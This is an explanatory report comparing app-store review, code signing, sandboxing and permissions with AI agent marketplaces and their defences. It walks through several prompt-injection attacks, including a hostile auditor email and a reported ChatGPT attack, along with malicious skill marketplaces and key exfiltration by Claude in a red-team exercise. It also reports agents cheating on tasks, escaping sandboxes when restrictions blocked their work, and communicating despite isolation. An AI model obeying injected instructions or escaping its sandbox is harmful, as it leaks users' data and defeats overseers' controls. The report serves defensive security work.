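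A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills, or about 85 of them, most likely produced from a template that imitated well-known brands. Without that actor, the rate would fall from about one skill in 630 to one in 1,370. Because one person with a script can double a marketplace's apparent danger, the number of separate attackers, or better still the number of installations, would better measure the risk to users, for the same reason that installs are a better measure than files on Android.

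The count of 157 malicious skills is also a minimum. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed as malicious and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 78 more. Most of the other skills in the sample had functions that the tests never triggered. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills in which the first stage had found nothing.

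Later work confirms that malicious skills were still available after the ClawHub attacks. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned ClawHub, LobeHub and Vercel's Skills.sh. Human reviewers checked 359 flagged skills and confirmed that 131 were malicious, 82 of which posed as something harmless. Two existing scanners, SkillSpector and Cisco's Skill Scanner, missed most of those 82.

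The total covers three marketplaces, so it doesn't show that ClawHub's scanning failed. The low overall rate doesn't show that the scanning worked either, because Etteib and colleagues set a high threshold for flagging a skill, to limit the number needing human review, and concentrated on malicious instructions rather than malicious code. Also, once a marketplace removes everything its scanner recognizes, the only malicious skills left are those the scanner missed, and a second scanner of the same type will probably miss many of them too.

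### Reviewing instructions and reviewing code

A scanner designed for program code would have missed most of the flaws in the 157 skills. Liu and colleagues found 632, of which 84% were in the plain-language instruction files and only 8.5% were in scripts.

The flaws are only partly a new kind of attack. By the researchers' own classification, 209 of the 632 involved techniques such as manipulating the agent, hiding instructions or leaking its working text. At least 323 of the 532 flaws in instruction files must therefore have been more conventional, such as an instruction to download and run a program. A search for suspicious words can find many of these. In a laboratory test by Etteib and colleagues, a keyword search put the planted instruction among its five most suspicious passages in 86% of malicious skills. Their own method reached 95% with ten passages, but the test had only 21 malicious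 skills, so the difference is two skills.

The remaining flaws are harder to catch because the same instruction can be harmless in one skill and harmful in another. A backup skill has good reason to copy a folder to an outside server, but a calculator skill that does so is stealing the user's files. Many defences against prompt injection (text that makes an AI system follow a stranger's instructions when it reads it) work by separating the user's instructions from everything else. Etteib and colleagues point out that this can't work for skills, since a skill is supposed to give the agent instructions.

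Their detector instead uses a small model to find the passages that receive the most attention, which is the weight the model gives to each part of the text. A more capable model then judges those passages. In most of the attacks the detector missed, the small model found the right passage but the second model classified it as harmless.

A skill may also behave differently from one run to the next. An app's developer has fixed its possible steps in code, whereas a model chooses the steps each time, and its choice can depend on the user's wording or on which other skills are installed. Anthropic advises organizations to test a skill on every model they use. Even so, a few tests can miss a lot. If a skill did something harmful in one run out of 20, eight independent tests would miss it about two-thirds of the time. (The failure rate is invented for the illustration.)

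Legitimate security tools also make review harder. A program that tests a company's defences does much of what an attacker's program does, and a password manager has to handle passwords. Liu and colleagues found 605 skills that looked suspicious when run but that they didn't confirm as malicious. Most were harmless tools of this sort. Etteib and colleagues put 80 skills in a separate category for offensive security tools.

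A large advantage of plain language is that reviewers can read it, whereas Apple's reviewers receive a finished program. A skill's instructions should be under 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read. ClawHub gained nearly 32,000 listings between March 20 and June 22, 2026, and reading the instructions of every one would have taken about 15 full-time reviewers. Checking scripts, updates and outside services would have taken more time, but a large AI company could afford human review on this scale, though an open-source project probably could not.

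### Why most alarms are false

Automated scanning is cheaper, but malicious skills are rare enough to cause a problem even for a good scanner. As an illustration, take the 98,380 skills and assume that exactly 157 are malicious. Suppose that a scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 141 | 16 | 157 |
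| Harmless | 4,911 | 93,312 | 98,223 |
| All skills | 5,052 | 93,328 | 98,380 |

The scanner raises about 5,050 alarms, of which about 141 (2.8%) are correct. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take one reviewer about 32 working weeks. Blocking every flagged skill automatically would avoid that work, but the marketplace would reject about 35 harmless skills for each malicious one. For half the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.14% of harmless skills.

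The same scanner would have looked good on ClawHub in February. It would have flagged about 430 of the 2,857 skills Koi examined, and 71% of those alarms would have been right. A marketplace that adds scanning during an attack may therefore get good results at first, then see the proportion of false alarms rise as the attack subsides.

The real figures are close to the illustration. In the search by Liu and colleagues, 3.7% of the skills flagged at the first stage were malicious. Running the skills raised the proportion to 21%, which still left about four false alarms for every real attack. The researchers report that 99.6% of their system's alarms were correct, but they measured this on a test set in which half the skills were malicious. Other scanners flag far more skills. Liu and colleagues cite one earlier analysis that marked 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and report that Cisco's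 scanner rated 10.7% as critical. Such labels may help a company decide which skills to read first, but a marketplace couldn't block that many skills without losing a large part of its catalogue.

### Which parts of mobile review carry over

The administrative parts of app review carry over easily to AI marketplaces, which can require a working demonstration account, explain rejections and hear appeals. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this. Automated scanning can also help decide what people should review, but it is much less reliable for making the final decision.

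Reviewers can test tool servers fairly well by using them as a customer would, because their operations are defined in advance. This works less well for skills, where reviewers would do better to read the text and run the skill many times. Approval may not last in either case. For example, a developer can change a tool server after review without submitting a new package.

AI marketplaces mostly lack Apple's control over how software reaches users. Few people can install an app that Apple has rejected, but anyone with a connector's web address can add it to Claude by hand, even if Anthropic hasn't listed it. Developers can publish a rejected skill on another marketplace or in a public code repository. Strict review in one directory therefore protects only the people who use no other source.

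An agent platform can get around this by checking add-ons when someone installs them, as Google does when it scans sideloaded Android apps. Anthropic's Enterprise scanner does this for uploaded skills and plugins, wherever they came from. It would do more good if it also covered small companies, which are the least likely to have someone who can read a skill and spot a problem.

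## Software that changes after it has been approved

Reviewing an app before publication protects people only if they run the version the reviewer inspected. Phones enforce this quite well for an app's code, but not for the material the app fetches from its developer's server. AI applications depend much more on such material. They can also change when their developer does nothing, for example when the model provider replaces the model.

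### Code signing and its gap

The main technical defence is code signing, which lets a phone detect alterations to a program. On an iPhone it works roughly like this:

1. The developer's software divides the program into small blocks and computes a hash of each. A hash is a short string of characters that will almost certainly come out different if anything in the block changes.
2. The developer signs the list of hashes with a secret key that Apple has linked to their account, and uploads the app.
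3. If the app passes review, Apple signs it with its own key.
4. The phone checks the signature when it installs the app. As it later loads each block into memory, it computes the hash again and refuses to run a block that doesn't match.

The developer of the receipt app therefore can't quietly replace its code after approval. They have to submit an update, describe any new features specifically to the reviewer, and wait for Apple's approval. Android phones accept an update only if it is signed with the same key as the installed version, which stops a stranger from replacing someone's banking app with a fake update.

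A valid signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is safe. If a reviewer misses a malicious function, the phone will verify that function along with the rest of the program.

Code signing also has a gap. An app may contain an interpreter, a component that reads and carries out instructions. The phone checks the interpreter's own code but treats the instructions as data, like a photograph, so the app can download new ones at any time. Apple covers this gap mainly with a rule, guideline 2.5.2, which requires apps to be self-contained and forbids them to download, install or run code that adds or changes features. It makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, provided that users can see and edit all the code. The rule also applies to iPhone apps that people in the EU and Japan get from other marketplaces.

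The rule covers only code. An app that downloads a new machine-learning model as a data file appears to comply, even if the new model makes the app behave quite differently.

### Changes on the server

Most apps have good reasons to download new data and settings. A shopping app needs today's prices, and many developers use remote settings to introduce a feature gradually or turn off a faulty one. None of this requires a new submission, so a dishonest developer can use the same settings to turn on something that Apple would have rejected.

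*Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation into a network of more than 400 apps and web domains. When someone downloaded one of the apps, it sent a server details such as the user's location and language. The server's reply determined whether the app showed an everyday service, such as language lessons, or a tool for making explicit images. Arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms seemed to be one trigger for the explicit tool. A reviewer who opened the app directly would probably have seen the everyday service, and code signing would have found nothing wrong because the app's code had not changed.

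Apple reports that in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had switched to fraud after approval, more than a third of the 166,899 apps it took down that year. It rejected fewer than half as many submissions, about 22,000, for hidden or undocumented features. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts apps and the other counts submissions, and because Apple may have rejected other deceptive apps on different grounds. Still, it suggests that Apple catches much of this deception only after publication. The 59,000 figure doesn't show how long those apps had been available or how many others Apple missed.

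On October 16, 2026, after repeated reports about nudify apps, Apple added guideline 2.5.19, which bans apps that behave one way during review and another way afterwards. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) describes the guideline as a restatement of an existing ban, and Apple acknowledged in its announcement that hidden features were already prohibited. Tsai objects that App Review can't prevent bait-and-switch and can only punish it later, regardless of the guidelines.

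Tsai is right that no reviewer can see what a server will send next month. A more explicit rule may make it easier to justify removing an app, but it doesn't help Apple find the apps that break it. To find them, Apple would have to keep trying apps after approval and reach them as customers do, including through ads.

### The dispute over apps that write apps

Guideline 2.5.2 became much more contentious in 2026 because of vibe-coding apps such as Replit, Vibecode and Anything. These apps let users create programs, and if a program runs inside the app, people are using software that no reviewer has seen, even though the app itself was approved. Apple was already facing a surge in submissions and could hardly review each of these programs.

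In March Apple was blocking updates to Replit and Vibecode. *The Hidden Problem With 'Vibe Coding' Apps on Apple's App Store* (Johnivan, 2026) reports Apple's position that it had no objection to vibe coding itself, only to apps that change what they do after review. On March 26 Apple removed the app Anything from the store. According to AIChief, the app's makers said they had already rewritten it four times to try to comply. Apple restored it on April 3, but AppleInsider found that it soon disappeared again.

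Anything's co-founder, Dhruv Amin, said Apple gave two reasons in a call: the app might download malicious code, and a user might build a harmful app, sideload it and falsely claim that it had passed App Review. The first reason fits the guideline, although the phone's sandbox would limit what malicious code could do. The second is a less convincing reason to ban an app builder, because people can write a harmful app on a computer and lie about its approval, and Apple supports AI coding agents in Xcode, its program for writing apps.

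According to 9to5Mac's interpretation, Apple accepts apps that help people build other apps, but not apps that change their own behaviour by running unreviewed code. On this interpretation, whether Apple accepts a new program depends largely on where it runs. In the phone's web browser it is a website, and Apple's guidelines recommend the web to developers whose ideas don't suit the store. Inside Replit's app, the same program counts as a change to Replit. The user may notice little difference and face much the same risk either way, so in these cases the rule seems to protect the meaning of Apple's approval more than the phone.

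Apple also deals with unreviewed software through Guideline 4.7, which lets an app offer mini apps, chatbots and plug-ins that are not part of the package Apple inspected. The app's developer is responsible for all of them and must provide an index with links to each one. That is feasible for a catalogue of mini games but would be difficult for an app that writes a new program whenever someone asks for one.

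In May Apple approved Replit's first update in four months. iClarified's *Replit Resolves App Store Dispute With Apple, Releases Agent 4 for iPhone* (2026) notes that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had disputed Apple's interpretation of the rule and said he was willing to go to court. According to AppleInsider, neither company said whether Replit had changed how its app works. Other developers therefore can't tell from the outcome what Apple will allow.

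The same month, The Information reported that Apple was designing a system to allow apps with AI agents while keeping its security and privacy standards. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* explains that agents pose a similar problem to vibe coding because they can make their own small apps and carry out complex actions without supervision. Apple also wanted to prevent accidents like those in which agents have deleted people's content.

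Apple has not announced such a system. Its June guideline changes dealt with low-quality apps, user-generated content and spam (MacRumors, *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps*, 2026), and its October changes didn't address agents either. On December 6, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Apple had discussed a store for agents, in which downloading an app could also install an agent from the same developer. *Apple Is Considering an App Store for iPhone AI Agents* (Quintet, 2026) points out that the report doesn't specify what such an agent could do or what access it would need. Gurman estimates that the App Store earns Apple more than $20 billion a year, so Apple has commercial as well as safety reasons to keep agents attached to apps.

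Apple's plans for Siri are more definite. Developers can use a system called App Intents to declare which actions Siri may perform in their apps. Reviewers then have a fixed list of actions to check, even though a model will choose when to use them. Developers are already testing App Intents with the new AI version of Siri, and Apple will accept submissions in the spring.

### Four sources of change in an AI application

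The add-on that reconciles a finance team's invoices could pass a reviewer's tests on Monday and behave differently by Friday, for any of four reasons.

An AI skill's author may have changed its files after it was approved. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found attackers had cloned skills and added password-stealing instructions only after the copies had gained installs.

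The material that an add-on reads may change after it is approved. Jia and colleagues found that many skills rely on external services. On a phone, text from a server usually remains text, so Apple can let apps download content while forbidding them to download code. An agent may treat any text as an instruction, so the distinction between content and code breaks down. Anthropic's ban on add-ons that tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere is the nearest equivalent to Apple's guideline 2.5.2. But an agent that handles invoices has to read emails from strangers, and those emails may contain instructions.

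An application's behaviour can change a great deal while its code stays the same if someone replaces the model it uses. The developer might switch to a cheaper model, or the provider might retire the old one. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how much this could matter by measuring how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ran from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the same provider can also differ widely, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and the difference might be much smaller for an add-on that matches invoices to payments. Replacing the model can also make an application safer.

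Finally, the agent may have changed its own memory. Many agents save notes from one session for use in the next. Suppose someone on the finance team tells the agent to stop asking about a particular supplier's invoices. If the agent saves this as a general rule, it may stop asking about other suppliers too. An instruction hidden in an email could also get into the notes and keep affecting the agent after the email is deleted. A reviewer can't test for this in advance, because each user's agent will have different notes.

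### Fixed versions and signed manifests

The simplest remedy is to lock an add-on to one version. The agent platform records a hash of the add-on's files and loads them only if they still match that hash. This would have protected people who installed one of the cloned skills before the attackers altered it, at least until they accepted an update.

However, locking an app to one version also blocks security fixes. iPhone users let the phone install nearly all app updates automatically, so if people had to approve every new version, many would probably keep an old and vulnerable one. A marketplace could instead scan each update and then deliver it automatically. Developers can often lock the version of a model too, but providers eventually retire old models, so this only postpones the change.

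A signed manifest covers more because it lists an application's parts, such as its files, its model, the tool servers it uses and the access it needs. The signature lets the platform detect any change to the list. But the attackers that Zenity Labs found were publishing their own copies, so a publisher's signature on the altered version would have been valid. A signature from the marketplace would be more useful if the marketplace checked every version before signing it, as Apple does.

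A manifest can't fully describe what happens on someone else's computer. If it lists a tool server's operations, the platform can detect when one is added or reworded, but not when the server starts keeping copies of the invoices it receives. The manifest can also name a model, but users generally have to trust the provider about which model produced a reply.

### Testing again after a model update

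Testers can check directly for a change in behaviour by rerunning the application whenever its model changes. The rarer the bad behaviour, the more runs they need. If a model cheats in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it cheat at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The last column of the table gives the smallest *n* for which that chance reaches 95%, based on Gray Swan's results.

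| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Runs needed to see cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |

A handful of runs would reveal the worst replacements, so there is little excuse for skipping the test. Finding rarer problems across a whole marketplace is more expensive. Running each of ClawHub's 68,096 skills 72 times would take about 4.9 million runs, which would cost $490,000 for every new model at an invented price of 10 cents per run. Testing only the most popular tenth would cost about $49,000 and cover nearly half of downloads. Model providers know about a new model before anyone else, so they could help by letting marketplaces test it before the old one is retired.

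But testers find only the problems they look for. A tool server can also behave well whenever it detects a tester, just as the apps in the WIRED investigation showed different versions to different people.

### Reviewing limits in place of behaviour

Reviewers could also focus less on predicting what an application will do and more on checking what it is able to do. Apple's guideline 4.7 partly works this way. An app needs Apple's permission to give its mini apps or plug-ins access to the phone's built-in functions, and it needs the user's agreement each time it shares the user's data with one of them. Those limits stay the same when the mini apps change.

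A reviewer would confirm that the invoice add-on can read one folder and write to one spreadsheet but can't send email. After that, a new model or a corrupted memory might make it reconcile the invoices badly, but it couldn't email a confidential attachment to a stranger. The add-on would need another review only when its developer wanted more access. Limiting access this way seems the most promising remedy, because it covers all four sources of change and doesn't require anyone to notice them.

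Limiting the actions an application is permitted to take does not prevent harm it can cause within those limits. An agent that must be allowed to pay bills can pay a fraudulent one. A nudify app and an ordinary photo editor both take in a photograph and return a picture, so they may need exactly the same access. The platform also has to enforce the limits, or a reviewer achieves very little by approving a short list of permitted actions.

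## Sandboxing

A phone's operating system uses a sandbox to limit what each app can reach. Makers of agents now use much of the same technology, but an agent can do serious harm without leaving its sandbox.

### How phones keep apps apart

Android runs on Linux, which has long kept different people's files separate on a shared computer. As Android's *Application Sandbox* explains, Android treats each app as if it were a different person. For the receipt app, this works roughly as follows:

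1. When someone installs the app, Android gives it a user ID of its own and a private folder.
2. The app runs under that ID in its own process, meaning a running program with its own memory.
3. When the app tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether that ID has access. If the file belongs to a banking app, the kernel refuses.
4. If the app needs something that apps share, such as the photo collection, it has to ask a system service, which checks the app's permissions before handing anything over.

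The kernel applies these checks to all of an app's code, whatever language the developer used. Google has since added further barriers, such as limiting the kinds of request an app can make to the kernel (Android 8) and stopping apps from browsing shared storage directly (Android 10). Phone makers can't leave the sandbox out, because Android's *9.2. UID and Process Isolation* requires it on every device.

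iOS reaches much the same result. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each app gets a home directory in a randomly assigned place and can obtain anything outside it only through services that iOS provides. Some features, such as iCloud, also require an entitlement, which is a declaration signed into the app. The app can't change its entitlements after signing, and it can't alter the operating system, which sits on a read-only part of the disk.

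Suppose the receipt app contains spyware that its reviewer missed. The spyware can copy the receipts people photograph and send them to a stranger, but it can't open the banking app's files or read messages in another app. The reviewer's mistake exposes users' receipts instead of everything on their phones.

### What the phone sandbox leaves open

A sandbox doesn't stop an app from misusing access it has been granted. For example, a flashlight app can still copy an address book that the user has let it read.

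The sandbox also treats everything inside an app as one program. Developers often include other companies' code libraries, for instance to show advertising or count users. A library runs under the app's user ID, so it can generally access whatever the app can. If the same company's library is in a person's weather, shopping and dating apps, the company may be able to combine what it learns from all three, even though the sandbox keeps the apps separate.

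Finally, the sandbox is software and has flaws. An attacker normally has to compromise the Linux kernel to break out of a properly configured Android sandbox, but Android's documentation describes the individual protections as "not invulnerable".

Data can also cross between apps without any break-in. Android apps used to be able to make their files readable by every other app on the phone. This led to leaks, and malware often exploited it to target apps with sensitive data, such as email clients. Google now forbids it for apps built for Android 9 or later. Researchers have studied such leaks mainly through taint analysis, which marks sensitive data and follows it through a program. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, notes that researchers have widely used it to follow data within and between mobile apps.

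### What current agents isolate

Agent makers can use the isolation features built into computers to confine the code an agent runs. Makers differ in how much they confine and in which limits they turn on by default. The table lists the default limits for two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

| Product | Files | Network | Credentials (passwords and access keys) |
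| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, with its sandbox switched on | Commands read almost anywhere, write mainly in the project folder | No outside address until someone or something approves it | Commands can read files that hold them, unless the user blocks this |
| Codex on the user's computer | Reads almost anywhere, writes in the project folder | Off | May sit in files that Codex can read |
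| Codex in the cloud | A container separate from the user's computer | Off once the agent starts work | OpenAI removes configured secrets before the agent starts |
| Claude Cowork in the cloud | On the user's computer, only folders the user has connected | Approved addresses only, with exceptions for some tools | Keys to connected services stay outside the sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, Anthropic applies it only to shell commands, the text commands with which an agent runs programs. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do tool servers on the user's computer. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Claude can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and depending on the settings, the user, a second model or nobody has to approve. No phone app can ask to leave its sandbox because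 something inside it didn't work. (Companies can switch off the retry and require the sandbox for all their staff.)

Codex has stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a local sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that blocks network access and limits writing to the project folder. Codex can still read files almost anywhere, as OpenAI explains in its account of the Windows version. This broad read access is much riskier once a user turns the network on, because a stolen password could then be sent to an attacker.

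In Cowork's cloud sessions, the only credentials in the sandbox are access tokens that expire within hours. Anthropic calls connected services from its own servers, so the credentials for a user's mailbox never enter the sandbox, but the agent can still request the mailbox's contents. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, not what Claude reads or does. Web search and tool servers aren't subject to Cowork's network limits, and when Claude controls the screen directly, no sandbox separates it from the user's apps.

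Browser sessions are especially hard to isolate because an agent often needs sites where the user has already logged in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which Google's Chrome agent has two lists for each task, one of sites it may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. If the task is to buy ingredients for a recipe, the agent might read a cookery site and fill a basket at a supermarket, but it couldn't open the user's banking site. Google's first version tracked only the second list. The model also has no direct access to stored passwords.

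Developers who build their own agents have to arrange all this themselves. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises them to run each workload in an isolated environment, separate users who must not share data, and allow traffic only to approved addresses. This is good advice, but developers can ignore it, whereas Android developers can't choose whether the phone confines their apps.

### Where agent sandboxes have failed

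Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports failures, including one in a planned exercise in February 2026. An Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told Claude to read a file of cloud-service keys and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's safeguards in the model check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. With Claude Code's sandbox on and its normal approval settings, a command could still have read the keys, but it couldn't have sent them to an unfamiliar address without a further decision. The best argument for sandboxing agents is that a sandbox doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it works even when the model has completely misread the situation.

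Anthropic's list of approved addresses caused a different failure. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed traffic there. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read the user's other files and uploaded them to that account. The sandbox, which Anthropic said "worked perfectly," allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

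Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It now treats approving an address as permission to use everything available there. By that standard, many ordinary lists of approved addresses allow far too much, because anyone who can upload files to a large site like GitHub can use it to receive stolen files.

Other flaws resembled those in phone systems. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three ways to make Claude Code run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic says the long-established isolation software underneath its products has been dependable, and the parts it built itself were often the weakest. Phone sandboxes have an advantage because Google and Apple have been repairing them for well over a decade.

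Agents also put more strain on a sandbox than most apps do. A receipt app tries to get out only if someone wrote it to, but an agent may try because a restriction is in the way of its task. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox for that reason. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation communicated with one another, although they were meant to work in isolation. A sandbox for agents must therefore withstand a capable program looking for openings.

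Stronger isolation makes agents harder to oversee. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the product's original sandbox, a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### The hostile email

Suppose the finance team's agent runs in a sandbox with no flaws. It can read the team's mailbox and one folder of supplier documents, and it can send email. Someone asks it to deal with the day's invoices.

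1. The agent opens the new messages. One of them, apparently from an auditor, explains that assistants processing this mailbox should reply with the current supplier contract so that the auditor can verify it.
2. The agent platform puts that message into the same text as the user's request, because the model has to read both to do its job.
3. The model takes the auditor's request to be part of the task.
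4. The agent opens the contract, attaches it to a reply and sends it to the attacker.

Every check works correctly. The agent has permission to read the folder and use the mail account, and the mail server is on the approved list. A log would record an authorized user sending an email. The attacker hasn't broken into anything. OpenAI points out that such attacks on its browser agent target the agent itself instead of a flaw in the software around it.

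A real attack on ChatGPT worked much like this. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email opened with small talk and plausible business about a company restructuring. It then said the reader's assistant was fully authorized to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in 50% of tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

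Models have since become harder to manipulate. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Claude model, in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in about 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted most attacks made directly in a chat, but that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

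Even these low rates leave a substantial risk, because email costs almost nothing to send. At 0.1%, an attacker who sent one message to each of 100,000 agents would succeed about 100 times, though real emails may do better or worse than the benchmark's attacks. A company with one mailbox might reasonably accept that risk, but the maker of an agent with millions of users should expect some attacks to work.

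### The confused deputy

Computer scientists have an older name for this, the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that has its own powers and carries out requests for others. Someone who lacks those powers gets the deputy to use them on their behalf.

In the standard example, the deputy is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler has permission to write to a billing file, where it records what each user owes. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name. Because the request comes from the compiler, the operating system allows it, and the output overwrites the billing records. Phones have had the same problem, and Android's documentation lists confused deputy flaws among the results of letting apps share files too freely.

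The classic remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and the attack would fail because the user has no token for the billing file. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a capability-based design for coding agents. Under the same approach, an email could not give the finance team's agent new powers, whatever its text.

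It is hard to tell whose request an agent is carrying out. A compiler receives each user's request separately, so a programmer can give each request the right permissions. An agent's model receives everything as one text, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that agent systems deliberately combine instructions and data this way. By the time the agent is about to send the contract, nothing reliably shows whether the request came from the user or the email.

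### Keeping untrusted text away from the power to act

Several designs try to restore that separation outside the model. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the choice of steps from the data that the steps handle. For the invoices, a design of this type would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes out the steps: open today's messages, find the supplier and amount in each, and add them to the spreadsheet.
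2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and fills in the suppliers and amounts.
3. Ordinary software carries out the steps, keeps track of which values came from a message, and checks each action against a set of rules.

The hostile email might cause the second model to report a wrong amount, but it can't add a step that sends the contract, because the plan was complete before any model read the email. This design is less flexible. If the user says "do whatever the client asks for in their latest message", the planner can't write the steps without reading the message, which would again let a hostile email influence the plan.

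*CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, describes some alternatives. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity attach labels to data so that software can prevent untrusted text from influencing certain actions. Progent lets developers write rules for which tools an agent may use. IsolateGPT is the closest to phone sandboxing because it runs each untrusted extension in a separate compartment.

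Tests of such designs have produced conflicting results. Many report strong security and little loss of usefulness, but *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) attributes this partly to benchmarks whose tasks and attacks are too limited. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, produced much less favourable results. It tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent, both adapted to agents that work through shell commands, with five models on 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither control clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64–75% of its original level for three of the four models measured. The CaMeL-style control reduced usefulness less.

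This doesn't show that the original designs fail. The controls could do better with narrowly defined tools, because one shell command can do almost anything on a computer, and rules loose enough to allow useful commands may also allow harmful ones. The test could also have missed a modest benefit. If, hypothetically, 20% of attacks had succeeded without a defence, the margin of error on 200 trials would have run from about 15% to 26%. In the same study, Llama models specially trained against prompt injection did measurably better than ordinary ones. For now, a company shouldn't assume that adding one of these controls to an existing agent will protect it.

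Commercial products use looser versions of the same idea. Chrome's agent has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. Parker explains that the critic receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page can't manipulate it directly. A similar critic for email would probably reject sending a contract when the user had asked for invoices to be filed. It would have more trouble if the user had asked the agent to answer the auditor's questions, since sending a document could then be what the user wanted.

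ChatGPT's defence focuses on outgoing information. A mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, Safe Url blocks the transmission or shows the user what would be sent. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to lie to the worker sometimes, so a separate system limits how much the worker can refund.

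### What carries over from phones

Code isolation carries over well from mobile apps to AI agents. The tools are mature, run on ordinary computers, and limit the damage whether the cause is a malicious skill, a bad model or a user who pasted the wrong prompt, so agent makers have less excuse for leaving them off by default. Sandboxing can also mean fewer interruptions for users. Anthropic found that adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%.

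Add-ons would be easier to confine if they had to declare what they need, as iPhone apps do with entitlements. Because skills make no binding declaration, Li and colleagues argue, neither users nor auditing tools can tell whether a skill's sandbox is tight enough. The invoice skill might need one folder or the whole disk, and the platform has to guess. (Models that people download and run themselves may have no sandbox at all.)

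Isolating apps from one another carries over less well to AI agents. A phone is safer because the mail app, the banking app and the photo editor can't see each other's data. People want an agent because it can take data from one app and use it in another, so the boundary has to go around the task instead. Anthropic notes that prompt injection requires both access to outside content and the ability to take a harmful action, and that removing either makes an attack harder.

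The finance team's agent, for example, could draft replies and leave the sending to a person. If it has to send some email itself, the mail system could restrict it to known suppliers and refuse attachments from the contracts folder. The agent would be a little less convenient, and a supplier whose account had been hacked could still cause trouble, but the team wouldn't have to rely on the model to recognize every dishonest email it reads.

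## Permissions and consent prompts

A permission lets an app use something the sandbox would otherwise block. The receipt app can't work without the camera, so someone has to decide whether it gets access and for how long. Apple and Google have left most of these decisions to users, and researchers have measured how well users make them.

### Android's list at installation

Android originally showed users a list of the permissions an app needed, as declared by its developer, before they installed it. Users could accept the whole list or cancel. Google didn't yet review apps, so a lot depended on whether people read the list.

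For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 observed people whose attention the researchers could assess, four looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it.

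Few people understood the permissions either. The survey asked each person what three permissions allowed, and only eight of 302 people got all three right. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% of people correctly thought it allowed calls, but 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card. The marking was strict, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option, so many people had a rough idea of what they were accepting.

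Repetition made the warnings even less effective. About 90% of apps showed one, and one participant stopped worrying about location access because so many apps asked for it. Still, a fifth of the participants observed in person could describe a time when they had canceled an installation because of permissions.

### Requests at the moment of use

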